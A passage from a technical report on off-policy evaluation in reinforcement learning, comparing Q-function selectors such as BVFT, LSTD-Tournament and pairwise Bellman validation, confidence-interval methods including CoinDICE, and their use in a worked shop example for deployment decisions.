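Because an RKHS is less expressive than L2, L2 selection tolerates more mismatch between the log and the target policy, while kernel selection tolerates poorer candidates. Miyaguchi suggests that the advantage of L2 selection may matter more, because a bad set of candidates can raise the L2 norm to at most C, whereas a jump in the density ratio can make its RKHS norm infinite. This argument is not decisive, since the kernel link function stays finite even when the RKHS norm is infinite.

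The analyst also has different choices to make under each method. Kernel selection needs a kernel, and the best one depends on the unknown density ratio. L2 selection requires only the list of candidates, but that list also supplies the stand-in for B.

For K candidates and n transitions, the computing times grow as follows.

| Method | Horizon of H steps | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| L2 selection | H·K²·n | K·n^(5/4) + K²·n |
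| Kernel selection | H·K·n² | K·n² |

With eight candidates, 480 transitions and ten steps, L2 selection takes about 300,000 operations and kernel selection about 18 million. Kernel selection is faster only when there are more candidates than transitions.

The infinite-horizon versions save time by averaging the functions from successive rounds of fitted Q-evaluation. In the Bellman residual of this average, the terms from neighbouring rounds cancel, leaving the average regression error plus a remainder of at most C divided by the number of rounds. Miyaguchi's theory requires at least n^(1/4) rounds, which is enough as n tends to infinity but can be far too few in practice. With 10,000 transitions, ten rounds meet this requirement. If γ is 0.99 and every reward is 1, the true value is 100, but the average of the first ten functions is only 5.3.

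### The inventory experiment

Miyaguchi tested both methods on a simulated inventory problem. The log had 480 transitions from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Each target policy mixed this random policy with an expert policy, so a larger share of expert actions meant a larger mismatch with the log. The candidates were eight versions of fitted Q-evaluation using boosted decision trees, with 1, 2, 4, ..., 128 trees. The six kernels had the form exp(−distance/σ), with two distance measures and σ equal to 0.1, 1 or 10. The horizon was 10 or 30 steps, without discounting.

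The outcome measure was the selected estimate's error minus the best candidate's error, averaged over ten runs. L2 selection did better than kernel selection with most kernels. Its advantage was clearest at the longer horizon and when the target policy mostly followed the expert, where the theory predicts that mismatch hurts kernel selection most.

The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but the result has other possible explanations. Four of the six kernels had an extreme bandwidth. Miyaguchi scaled each feature to unit variance, so with four features, two random state-action pairs would typically be about 2.8 apart. The kernel value for such a pair would be about exp(−28) for σ = 0.1 and 0.75 for σ = 10. The narrow kernel brings back the double sampling problem, and the wide one tests little more than the average residual. Either problem could make kernel selection worse even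 if the density ratio were smooth. The experiment did not measure the density ratio's norms.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the size of the bounds. With eight candidates, 480 transitions and 95% confidence, the linear bound on the sampling term alone is at least nine times the largest possible error at ten steps, and at least 28 times at 30 steps. The outcome measure is relative to the best candidate, so it doesn't show whether any candidate was accurate. With one environment, one kind of regression and ten runs, the experiment supports L2 selection as a reasonable default for similar problems, but it can't establish how the advantage depends on coverage.

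Miyaguchi also notes that the 2022 analysis applies only to methods that resemble fitted Q-evaluation, but an analyst may want to compare Q-functions from minimax methods or simulators as well. Several selectors accept any list of Q-functions and build their critics from that list.

### Partitions built from pairs of candidates

The batch value-function tournament (BVFT) compares candidates two at a time. Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang proposed it as a theoretical algorithm, and Zhang and Jiang made it practical and adapted it to policy evaluation. To score Q_i against Q_j, the analyst

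1. rounds both functions to a chosen resolution,
2. groups logged transitions into cells, so that both rounded functions are constant within each cell,
3. averages the targets r + γ·Q_i(s′, π(s′)) within each cell, and
4. takes the root mean square difference between Q_i and these averages.

The score of Q_i is the largest result over all j, and the candidate with the smallest score wins. In symbols, the score is

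max over j of ‖Q_i − Π_ij BQ_i‖₂,

where Π_ij replaces a function by its average in each cell.

Apart from rounding, Q_i is constant in each cell, so the score for one pair is the L2 norm of the cell-averaged Bellman residual. This is a dual norm whose critics are the L2 functions constant in each cell, so the resolution controls how expressive the critic space is. The number of cells depends on the range of the Q-functions and the resolution, but not on the state dimension.

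BVFT doesn't require completeness, because averaging within cells never increases the largest difference between two functions. Applying B and then averaging therefore multiplies that difference by at most γ. If Q^π is constant in each cell, it is the only function that these two steps leave unchanged. So when Q_j is Q^π, any wrong Q_i has a positive score, as long as the log covers every state-action pair.

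With a very fine resolution, each cell contains one transition, so the cell average is that transition's target. The score becomes the root mean square temporal-difference error, which has double-sampling bias. With a very coarse resolution, rounding errors dominate. Zhang and Jiang try a range of resolutions and keep the one with the smallest score. In their experiments, this did about as well as the best fixed resolution chosen in hindsight.

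Their guarantee for policy evaluation uses a prescribed resolution, which depends on a constant A that measures how well the log covers the state-action pairs. For an error of ε·C in the Q-function, it requires on the order of

A²·ln(K/δ) / (ε⁴·(1−γ)⁴)

transitions, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With A = 4, γ = 0.99, ten candidates, 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁴ transitions before constants and logarithmic factors. If Q^π is not among the candidates, the bound adds (2 + 4√A)/(1−γ) times the supremum error of the best one, which is 1,000 times that error in the same example.

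BVFT has done much better in practice than this guarantee suggests. On five Atari games, Zhang and Jiang used it to rank policies by how well their Q-functions satisfied the Bellman optimality equation. With 50,000 transitions, the rankings were about as good as those from fitted Q-evaluation with a million. BVFT also beat the squared temporal-difference error on two control tasks with deterministic transitions, where that error is an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman residual. A less expressive critic space can therefore give a better ranking even when the L2 norm is easy to estimate.

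On three simulated robots with continuous actions, the Q-functions that came with the policies were poor, and no selector consistently beat a random ranking. Zhang and Jiang then fitted new Q-functions with several versions of fitted Q-evaluation and used BVFT to choose one for each policy. The resulting value estimates were more accurate than those from the best single version.

### Candidates as critics

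LSTD-Tournament, from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, uses the candidates themselves as critics. The score of Q_i is

max over k of |E_n[Q_k·(Q_i − r − γ·Q_i(s′, π(s′)))]|,

where E_n is the average over the log. There is no resolution or kernel to choose.

The score comes from applying LSTD to two candidates at a time, with Q_i and Q_j as the features. If one of them is Q^π, then Q^π is linear in the features, with coefficients (1, 0) or (0, 1). The averages in the score measure how badly each of these coefficient vectors violates the LSTD equations.

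The guarantee assumes that Q^π is among the K candidates and that each LSTD matrix pairing Q^π with another candidate is invertible. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy-value error is then at most

(24·C³/σ)·√(ln(8K/δ)/n),

where σ is the smallest singular value of any of these matrices. The rate of n^(−1/2) is much better than BVFT's n^(−1/4), but σ can be tiny when two candidates are nearly proportional. This is common when candidates come from the same method with slightly different settings. The bound then becomes very large, even though choosing the wrong one of two similar functions does little harm.

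The main experiments in the paper use a variant with Q_i and the difference Q_j − Q_i as features, each divided by its standard deviation in the logged data. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this scaling can fail when a critic varies mainly in rare states. If the validation data miss those states, the estimated standard deviation is too small, and dividing by it magnifies the noise.

### Differences as critics, with a penalty

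Pairwise Bellman validation, the method that van der Laan and colleagues propose, uses the differences h = Q_i − Q_j as critics. When Q_j is Q^π, this critic is exactly the error of Q_i. The score of Q_i is the largest value, over all j, of

|E_n[h·(Q_i − r − γ·Q_i(s′, π(s′)))]| − ¼·|E_n[h·(h − γh′)]|,

where h′ is the value of h at (s′, π(s′)). The list of comparators includes the zero function, which the method cannot select.

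The guarantee requires coercivity. Let Q_k be the candidate closest to Q^π in the L2 norm. For some κ between 0 and 1, every difference h between Q_k and another candidate or the zero function must satisfy

|E_μ[h·(h − γh′)]| ≥ κ·‖h‖₂².

The penalty limits how much a bad competitor can raise Q_k's score. Let g be the L2 norm of Q_k's Bellman residual and t the L2 norm of the difference h between Q_k and a competitor. With unlimited data, the first term in Q_k's score is at most g·t and the penalty is at least κt²/4, so the score is at most g²/κ for any t. Another candidate at distance t from Q_k has a score of at least ¾·κt² − g·t when compared with Q_k, which exceeds g²/κ once t is larger than 2g/κ. The candidate with the lowest score is therefore within 2g/κ of Q_k. For independent transitions, sampling error adds a term of order (1/κ)·√(ln(12K/δ)/n) to this bound.

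Without the penalty, a distant competitor can make the best candidate's score arbitrarily high. Van der Laan and colleagues construct problems with four states and four candidates in which the unpenalised method selects a function whose error is any chosen multiple of the smallest error among the candidates.

Unlike the condition on LSTD matrices, coercivity can hold for nearly identical candidates, because both sides of the inequality shrink together. But it can be hard to verify. A simple sufficient condition is that γ²·b < 1, where b is the largest factor by which the frequency of any state-action pair can grow after one step under the target policy, starting from the log's distribution. To meet this condition when γ is 0.99, b must be below about 1.02, so the log must look almost as if the target policy had produced it.

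Without coercivity, some selection methods cannot reject a wrong function, as the two-state example shows. Suppose that rewards are zero, the second state makes up two thirds of the log, and the candidates are the correct function, which is zero, and a wrong function with values 1 and 2. The average of h·(h − γh′) is then exactly zero, so κ is zero. LSTD-Tournament and pairwise validation both give the wrong function a score of zero and cannot reject it. BVFT can, because the wrong function assigns the two states different values, which puts them in separate cells. Its score is then the full L2 norm of its residual, 0.49.

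Another remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each product in both averages by an estimated density ratio. The weighted averages approximate those under the occupancy ν, where coercivity always holds with κ = 1 − √γ. In the two-state example, the weights are 0.3 and 1.35, and the wrong function's score rises to 0.21. If γ is 0.99 and the weights are exact, the selected function's L2 error under ν is at most about 41 times the smallest error among the candidates, plus sampling error. Errors in the weights add another term to this bound.

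The analyst must also choose a density ratio. Van der Laan and colleagues use a similar tournament whose critics are the logarithms of ratios between candidate weight functions. It needs no coercivity assumption, because the corresponding Bellman operator for density ratios shrinks error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, under the distribution of the logged data. It does require the logged data to cover the starting pairs and every one-step move under the target policy.

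### A tournament with three candidates

The shop provides three candidates: the true Q-function, the earlier candidate with a policy value of 1.0, and the function that minimises the expected squared temporal-difference error. We assume unlimited data.

The earlier candidate's residuals, multiplied by μ, are 0.05 for ordering on an empty day, 0.2 for ordering on a stocked day and −0.067 for waiting on a stocked day. With the true Q-function as the critic, the test result is

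0.05 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.3 − 0.067 × 1.6 = 0.193.

The average is 0.317 when the critic is the candidate itself. Subtracting one average from the other gives 0.123, which is the average when the critic is the difference between the two functions. Since the true Q-function has no residual, h·(h − γh′) also averages 0.123. The penalty is a quarter of this average, and subtracting it leaves 0.0925. The table gives the other penalised results in the same way.

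| Candidate | Against true | Against earlier | Against minimising | Against zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Q-function | 0 | −0.0308 | −0.0003 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| Earlier candidate | 0.0925 | 0 | 0.0920 | 0.0458 | 0.0925 |
| Minimising function | 0.0008 | −0.0257 | 0 | −0.1739 | 0.0008 |

The next table compares these scores with those of the other selectors. All four state-action pairs have different Q-values, so at a fine enough resolution each pair has its own BVFT cell, and the BVFT score is the L2 norm of the residual.

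| Candidate | Policy value | Squared temporal-difference error | BVFT | LSTD-Tournament | Pairwise validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Q-function | 0.800 | 0.0133 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier candidate | 1.000 | 0.1517 | 0.385 | 0.317 | 0.0925 |
| Minimising function | 0.857 | 0.0119 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 0.0008 |

The three tournaments select the true Q-function, while the squared temporal-difference error selects the minimising function.

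With a finite log, the size of the critics matters. The true Q-function's temporal-difference error is 0.2 or −0.2 after waiting on a stocked day and zero otherwise. With the true Q-function as the critic, the noise in its test result has a standard deviation of 0.185/√n. The minimising function's score in LSTD-Tournament is 0.0095, which equals two standard deviations of this noise only when n is about 1,500. With the difference between the two functions as the critic, the noise is 0.0033/√n and the minimising function's test result is 0.0010, so about 42 transitions are enough. Large critics, such as the comparison with zero, are still noisy, but their penalties are much larger than the noise.

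The two functions are also nearly proportional. The smallest singular value of their LSTD matrix is 0.00044, so the error bound for LSTD-Tournament falls to 0.1 only after about 10¹⁴ transitions. Choosing the minimising function by mistake would increase the error by only 0.057.

These selectors are designed to pick an accurate Q-function, which doesn't always give the most accurate policy value. If the only candidates were the minimising function and the constant 0.8, pairwise validation would select the minimising function, even though the constant gives exactly the right policy value.

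### Results on Hopper and DeepOPE

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* tests selectors on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its candidates are the Q-functions of 15 altered simulators, which vary in gravity or in the amount of random force, rather than the outputs of fitted Q-evaluation, which can be unstable. One of the simulators serves as the real environment, so the correct Q-function is among the candidates. The experimenters estimate each required Q-value by averaging over 128 simulated trajectories. Each logged dataset has 3,200 transitions.

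LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector in these tests. Other selectors sometimes beat it but failed badly when the true environment changed. BVFT mostly gave the same results as the squared temporal-difference error, probably because 3,200 transitions were too few to fill its cells. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, because the choice matters little when candidates are very similar, and very different ones are easy to tell apart. When the log covered the target policies poorly, no selector did well everywhere, and LSTD-Tournament was worse than random choice in one environment.

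Van der Laan and colleagues reused this benchmark and added DeepOPE, which has eleven target policies for each of four simulated robots. Each robot has five logs of different quality, which gives 220 cases. For each case they fitted 60 Q-functions by fitted Q-evaluation, varying the network, learning rate and training time. The table shows the mean absolute policy-value error with 3,200 validation transitions. The DeepOPE errors are divided by the difference between the best and worst target policies' values.

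| Selector | Hopper, 15 candidates | Hopper, 15 candidates, poor coverage | Hopper, 5 candidates | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise validation, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, scaled differences | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

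On Hopper with 15 candidates, pairwise validation had 28% less error than the better version of LSTD-Tournament and 74% less than the squared temporal-difference error. The benchmark came from the LSTD-Tournament paper, so the choice of test is less likely to have favoured pairwise validation. But all the Hopper cases involve one robot and a few related policies, so they are far from independent. Poor coverage roughly tripled the error of pairwise validation, a larger effect than the choice between the tournaments.

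On DeepOPE, the four tournament scores differ by only 2%, and all are poor. Guessing the midpoint of the range for every policy would keep the error at or below 0.5, although an analyst wouldn't know the range. No candidate is exactly correct in this benchmark, and a selector can't do better than its best candidate.

Weighting increased the error on two of the three Hopper benchmarks, even though van der Laan and colleagues tempered the weights by taking their fifth roots, which turns a ratio of 32 into 2. Weighting helped in tests where they controlled the overlap between policies by having the logging policy pick one of the benchmark policies at the start of each trajectory, so that about one trajectory in ten or eleven followed the target policy. In those tests, weighted validation had a lower average error than unweighted validation and both versions of LSTD-Tournament at every sample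 size they report. On Hopper, the log-ratio tournament chose more accurate density ratios than an LSTD-based alternative, but using those ratios as weights did not consistently improve the final estimates of policy value.

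## Confidence intervals and the decision to deploy

Selecting a Q-function gives the analyst a single estimate of the target policy's value. A hospital or retailer deciding whether to replace its current policy also needs to know how low the true value could be. To get an interval, the analyst uses the critic space to measure the Bellman residual of every function in the value class, keeps the functions whose residual has dual norm at most a tolerance ε, and reports the smallest and largest J(Q) among them.

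This interval contains J(π) whenever Q^π is in the value class and passes the test, even if the critic space doesn't contain the density ratio. A poor critic space only makes the interval wider.

### Opposite effects of size

With unlimited data, the tolerance can be zero, since Q^π has no residual. Enlarging the value class can then add functions that meet this tolerance but cannot remove any, so the interval widens or stays the same. A larger critic space can only rule functions out, so the interval narrows or stays the same.

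The shop example shows both effects. Suppose every candidate has entries between 0 and 2. The analyst may also limit a candidate's spread, the difference between its largest and smallest entries. The entries of Q^π run from 0.4 to 1.6, a spread of 1.2. The marker critic equals 1 for the target policy's action in each state and 0 for the other action. The true policy value is 0.8.

| Value class | Constant critic | Constant and marker critics | Every function as a critic |
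|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at most 0.6 | 0.40 to 1.60 | 0.93 to 1.60 | No candidate passes |
| Spread at most 1.2 | 0 to 2 | 0.53 to 2 | 0.8 |
| Any spread | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.8 |

The constant critic is nearly useless here because its test result depends only on the entries for the two actions that the target policy never takes. The value class in the top row is too small to contain Q^π. With the constant critic, its interval includes 0.8 by luck. With two critics, the interval is narrower and wrong, and the analyst cannot tell this from the result. Only the largest critic class shows that the value class is too small.

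### An interval from either class

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, build an interval that is valid if either of two classes is right. One is a value class and the other is a class of weight functions v, which play the role of critics. Their starting point is the doubly robust estimate described earlier,

D(v, Q) = J(Q) − C·E_μ[v·(Q − BQ)],

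which equals J(π) if either Q = Q^π or v = w.

Suppose the value class contains Q^π. For any v, the largest D(v, Q) over the value class is then at least J(π), and the smallest is at most J(π). The analyst searches for the v that makes the upper bound as low as possible, and for the v that makes the lower bound as high as possible. This gives two numbers:

- U, the minimum over v of the maximum over Q, and
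- L, the maximum over v of the minimum over Q.

If instead the weight class contains w, the same reasoning applies with the roles of v and Q exchanged. For convex classes, the minimax theorem shows that the two endpoints keep their values but switch order, with U now the lower end and L the upper. The analyst can therefore compute both and take the smaller as the lower end, without knowing which class is correctly specified.

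The next table applies this to the shop. The function f has entries 0.4, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.2, as in the earlier example of a value class that is realizable but not complete.

| Value class | Weight class | U | L | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of Q^π and f | Constant 1 only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Constants | Mixtures of w and 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Mixtures of Q^π and f | Mixtures of w and 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
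| Constants | Constant 1 only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first row, only the value class is right, and the length of the interval reflects how poor the weight class is. In the second row, only the weight class is right, and U falls below L. If at least one class is right, the analyst can infer from this order that the value class is wrong. In the last row, both classes are wrong, and the interval has zero length and misses the true value by 0.2. Jiang and Huang leave open whether an interval can always be valid and also have a length that depends on the errors of both classes.

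With nonconvex classes, such as neural networks of a fixed size, the two numbers do not always swap exactly. When they don't, the bounds from the reversed order are tighter, but they are valid only if the true function is itself a member of the class, not just a mixture of members.

When the log doesn't cover everything the target policy visits, w doesn't exist, so no weight class can contain it. The analyst then has to rely on the value class and use L as the lower end of the interval. Jiang and Huang consider a log that has complete information about some states and none about the others. With suitable classes, choosing the policy with the highest L is the same as choosing the policy that would do best if every unlogged state gave the lowest possible reward forever.

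### Adding the sampling error

With a finite log, noise gives even Q^π a positive measured residual. In their 2021 paper, Feng and colleagues set the tolerance to the noise bound from the section on kernels, so that Q^π passes with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε = √(2c·ln(2/δ)/n),

where c is an upper limit on κ(x, x) times the squared temporal-difference error of Q^π. The interval over all functions in the value class that pass is the primal bound. Computing it requires an exact search of the value class. If the search stops early, the interval is too narrow.

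The dual bound avoids this danger. Let D_n be the version of D that uses averages over the log. For any weight function v in the critic space, the ends of the dual interval are

- the largest D_n(v, Q) over the value class, plus C·ε·‖v‖_F, and
- the smallest D_n(v, Q) over the value class, minus C·ε·‖v‖_F.

This is Jiang and Huang's interval for a correct value class, plus an error bar for noise. Every v gives a valid interval, so a poor search for v only makes the interval wider. If the value class is convex and at least one of its members strictly satisfies the primal constraint, the best v gives the primal bound exactly.

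The dual form also shows how the two classes interact when data is limited. A larger value class raises the largest D_n and lowers the smallest. A larger critic space offers more choices of v, and one close to w makes D_n nearly the same for every Q. But the norm of v multiplies the noise, so a rough or extreme v may widen the interval overall, and the best v is often smoother than w.

### Why the value class needs a limit

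If the value class contains every function, the interval is usually infinite. Adding a number z to Q^π in every state that never appears in the log, either as a state or as a next state, changes none of the measured temporal-difference errors, so the new function fits the log as well as Q^π does. The policy value computed from it differs from J(π) by z times the probability of starting in an unlogged state. With continuous states, that probability is typically 1, and z can be any number. Limiting the functions to values between 0 and C only narrows the interval to the range from 0 to C, which is uninformative.

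Feng and colleagues use a ball in a second RKHS as the value class, so their choice of radius assumes a bound on the norm of Q^π. They set the radius to ten times the norm of a Q-function fitted to the data. To test this choice, they built a problem with a known norm of Q^π and tried radii of 1, 10 and 100 times that norm. The radius had a large effect on the interval's width in very small logs, but much less from about 2,000 transitions onward.

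The analyst may choose the value class after looking at the logged data, for example by centring the ball on an estimate from fitted Q-evaluation. This is valid because the probability statement concerns only the noise in the measured residual of Q^π, which doesn't depend on the value class. The analyst can't choose the critic space this way.

If every function in a value class has a measured residual above ε, the analyst can reject the claim that the class contains Q^π, with at most a δ probability of rejecting a correct class. Passing this test doesn't confirm the class, because functions outside it may fit the log equally well, and any of them could be Q^π.

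### Lipschitz classes

*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses a value class that requires less structure than an RKHS ball. The class contains every function whose value changes by at most η per unit of distance between state-action pairs. The paper assumes deterministic rewards and transitions, so each logged transition gives the exact Bellman residual at its pair. The analyst can then require a zero residual at every logged pair without choosing critics or allowing for noise.

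The algorithm for the upper end keeps one number q_j for each logged pair x_j. The highest value that any function in the class can take at another pair x is

the minimum over j of q_j + η·(distance from x to x_j).

Each round applies the Bellman operator to this upper envelope and stores the results as the new numbers. If the starting numbers are high enough, the envelope falls in every round but never drops below Q^π, so the analyst can stop at any time with a valid bound. After t rounds, the remaining excess is proportional to γ^t. The lower bound works the same way, with an envelope that rises in every round but never exceeds Q^π.

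The width is at most 2·η·C times the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any state-action pair to the nearest logged one. With γ = 0.95 and η = 2, guaranteeing a width of at most 1 requires a logged pair within 0.0125 of every possible pair. On a regular grid, this takes 3,200 points in a unit square but about 900 billion in a six-dimensional unit cube. An RKHS ball can give narrower intervals in high dimensions, but it requires a stronger assumption about Q^π.

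We can't determine the right η from the log, because adding a tiny, very steep bump between logged pairs leaves the fit unchanged but makes the function's steepest slope arbitrarily large. Tang and colleagues instead derive a limit on η from the environment. If the reward changes by at most ρ per unit of distance and one step multiplies distances by at most T, then Q^π changes by at most ρ/(1 − γT) per unit of distance, as long as γT is below 1. The result applies to the optimal policy and to policies that ignore the state. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 20ρ if distances stay the same and 400ρ if they grow by 5% per step. If they grow by 6%, γT exceeds 1 and the result gives no limit.

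Estimates of ρ and T based on the largest slopes in the log tend to be too small. The analyst can check whether the upper envelope falls below the lower one at any logged pair. If it does, no function in the class fits the data, and η has to increase. Tang and colleagues raise it by 10% at a time, although in their experiments the first value usually passed.

### CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on sampling error. Its method, from the DICE family, searches for nonnegative weights that satisfy the equation defining the density ratio when tested with a chosen list of features, and estimates the policy value from the weighted rewards. The features act as the value class, since the method is exact with unlimited data if Q^π is a linear combination of them.

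If Q^π is not a linear combination of the features, the result with unlimited data is never too low but can be too high, because the method picks the weights with the highest average reward among those that pass. A short list of features lets more weights pass. In the units used here, the excess is at most 2C times the largest error of the best linear approximation to Q^π. Such an overestimate could lead an analyst to deploy a bad policy.

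The method computes an interval by reweighting the logged transitions, with a limit of ξ/n on how far the weights may be from uniform. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest policy value that any allowed weighting produces. For 95% confidence, ξ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Bootstrap methods produce similar variations by resampling the log many times and repeating the whole estimation on each sample, which takes much more computation.

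The 95% guarantee holds in the limit of a large log and assumes independent transitions, sufficiently expressive features and a unique solution. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, which depends on the VC dimensions of the classes for the weights and the Q-function. For a linear class, the VC dimension is roughly the number of coefficients. If the two dimensions add up to 11 and the log has 100,000 transitions, the theorem requires ξ to exceed 4,000. Since the width grows roughly with the square root of ξ, the interval would be more than 30 times as wide as the large-sample one. Dai and colleagues therefore use the large-sample version in their experiments.

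### Results in experiments

The capture rate is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. Statisticians usually call this coverage, but this report uses that word only for how well the log includes the target policy's visits. A 90% interval should have a capture rate of at least 90%, and among intervals that do, narrower ones are better.

| Interval | Test problems | Capture rate | Width |
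|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Huang | Pole balancing | Too low in small logs, 100% after bootstrapping | Narrower than the interval implied by minimax Q-function learning |
| Feng and colleagues, dual | Pendulum, pole balancing, diabetes simulator | 100% at the 90% level | Much narrower than importance sampling |
| Bootstrapped fitted Q-evaluation | Same three | Well below 90%, and zero in one problem | Narrower than the dual interval |
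| *CoinDICE* | Two-armed bandit, FrozenLake, Taxi | Close to the intended level | Narrower than importance sampling |

Jiang and Huang's theory does not account for sampling error, which explains why their intervals often missed the true value when the logs were small. Bootstrapping fixed this and widened the intervals only moderately, especially with larger logs. When Jiang and Huang enlarged the Q-function network and kept everything else fixed, the two bounds swapped order, as the theory predicts when a value class goes from too small to adequate.

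The dual interval has the opposite problem. Feng and colleagues found that it almost never missed the true value, even when they allowed a high failure rate, so it was wider than necessary. They attribute this partly to cautious choices of the radius and c. The width shrank roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2) and was smaller when the behaviour policy resembled the target policy. A narrow interval from bootstrapped fitted Q-evaluation can still miss the true value, because resampling can show how much an estimate varies from log to log but doesn't detect errors that every resample shares.

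*CoinDICE* estimates each capture rate from 200 simulated logs. In FrozenLake, a small grid with very random movement, the behaviour policy was worth 0.24 and the target policy 0.74, so the test involved a real change of policy. The results are less convincing for Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous actions. Dai and colleagues compared the Reacher interval with the median estimate of many neural networks trained on logged data, instead of the true value, so a bias common to all the networks would not count as a miss. Even by this lenient standard, the capture rate fell short of the intended confidence level, probably because the optimisation did not find the exact solution.

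Tang and colleagues mainly report interval widths. Their interval narrowed as the log grew on a pendulum, an HIV treatment simulator and a problem with a known Q-function. Updating 500 randomly chosen pairs per round gave almost the same width as updating all of them. For the HIV simulator, they lowered γ to 0.75 to obtain a reasonable η, so rewards more than a few steps ahead hardly counted.

### A deployment decision

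A cautious rule is to deploy the target policy only if the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds the value of the incumbent, the policy now in use. If the incumbent produced the log, its value is easier to estimate because the data need no correction for a change of policy. That estimate still has sampling error, so the rule should compare the lower end of the target's interval with the upper end of the incumbent's.

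In the shop example, the incumbent policy is the coin toss, and its exact value is 3/7, or about 0.43. Assume the shopkeeper knows this value. The target policy is worth 0.8, so deploying it is the right decision, but the shopkeeper doesn't know that and can only estimate the policy's value from the log.

Suppose the shopkeeper uses 95% dual intervals with a kernel that equals 1 for identical state-action pairs and 0 otherwise. The norm of a weight function is then the square root of the sum of its squared values. Because rewards are between 0 and 1, the temporal-difference errors of Q^π are at most 2 in absolute value, so c is 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the average outcomes in the log equal their expected values.

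The first value class contains every function between 0 and 2. The best weight function is w, whose norm is √(3.6² + 1.2²) = 3.79. With 10,000 transitions, ε is 0.054 and the error bar is 2 × 3.79 × 0.054 = 0.41. The second class contains only the functions on the straight line through Q^π and f whose values stay between 0 and 2. Weights of 1.2 for ordering on an empty day and 2.4 for waiting on a stocked day make D equal to 0.8 for every function on this line. Their norm is 2.68, so the error bar is 0.29. The third class contains only constants.

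| Value class | 700 transitions | Decision | 10,000 transitions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every function between 0 and 2 | 0 to 2 | Keep incumbent | 0.39 to 1.21 | Keep incumbent |
| Line through Q^π and f | 0 to 1.20 | Keep incumbent | 0.51 to 1.09 | Deploy |
| Constants | 0.98 to 1.42 | Deploy | Class rejected | None |

With 10,000 transitions, the decision depends on whether the shopkeeper is willing to assume that Q^π lies on the line, which cannot be proved from the log. The assumption is correct here, and it halves the data needed to justify deployment, from about 12,300 transitions to about 6,200.

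The constants show how a bad assumption can produce a narrow interval that is wrong. Their smallest possible residual is 0.197, so the test rejects all of them once ε falls below that number, at about 760 transitions. Just before this point, only a few constants still pass, and they give the narrowest interval in the table, which excludes the true value of 0.8. Deploying happens to be right here, but if the incumbent had been worth 0.9, the same interval would have led the shopkeeper to replace it with a worse policy.

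The choice of critic space can also change the decision. In the earlier table, with unlimited data and a spread of at most 1.2, the interval's lower end is 0 with the constant critic and 0.53 with the marker critic added, so only the second interval justifies deployment.

An analyst who compares many target policies and deploys the one whose confidence interval has the highest lower end needs all the intervals to hold at once. Dividing δ by the number of policies achieves this, but with 20 policies it widens the error bar at the 95% level by about 35%.

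### What the log can check

The assumptions behind an interval differ in how much the log can reveal about them.

| Assumption | What the log can show |
|---|---|
| The value class contains Q^π | That no function in the class fits, but not that the right one is present |
| The critic space contains a function close to w | A wide interval if it doesn't |
| One of Jiang and Huang's two classes is right | Which class is wrong, but only if the other is right |
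| The future environment matches the logged one | Nothing about changes after the log ends |
| No unrecorded factor influenced both actions and outcomes | Usually nothing |

Jiang and Huang warn against using their intervals in applications as they stand, because their validity depends on assumptions that nobody can verify and the method ignores unrecorded factors. The same caution applies to the other methods, since each needs a suitable value class.

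*CoinDICE* assumes independent transitions, although its results may extend to long trajectories in which the influence of the starting state fades quickly. The kernel interval is valid without independence, even if the log consists of one transition repeated many times, though the repeats don't narrow the interval.

*Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) allows for a changed environment. Its example is a medicine tested on young, healthy people and later prescribed to the elderly. For each state, the method considers every distribution of actions and next states within a chosen distance of the logged one, and reports the lowest resulting policy value. The distance depends on how far apart two states are, so a shift to a similar state counts as a small change. Using this distance adds a limit on how steeply the critics can vary. The analyst has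 to decide how large a change to guard against, and can't determine this from a log of the old environment.

### Can off-policy estimates rank policies?

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing the best of several policies is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating their values, even though choosing requires only their order. The proof adds a first step to any evaluation problem, at which one policy takes a known reward r and stops, while the other enters the original problem and follows the target policy. A method that reliably picks the better of the two therefore shows whether the target policy is worth more than r. Repeating the comparison with different values of r locates the target policy's value by bisection. If that value is between 0 and 100, seven comparisons locate it to within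 1.

The lower bounds for evaluation therefore also apply to selection. Without further assumptions, selection can require on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² trajectories for A actions, H steps and an allowed loss of ε. With four actions, ten steps and a loss of 0.1, this is about 26 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Selection can be much easier in particular cases. For example, if all the policies are equally good, any choice is correct, even though their common value may be hard to estimate.

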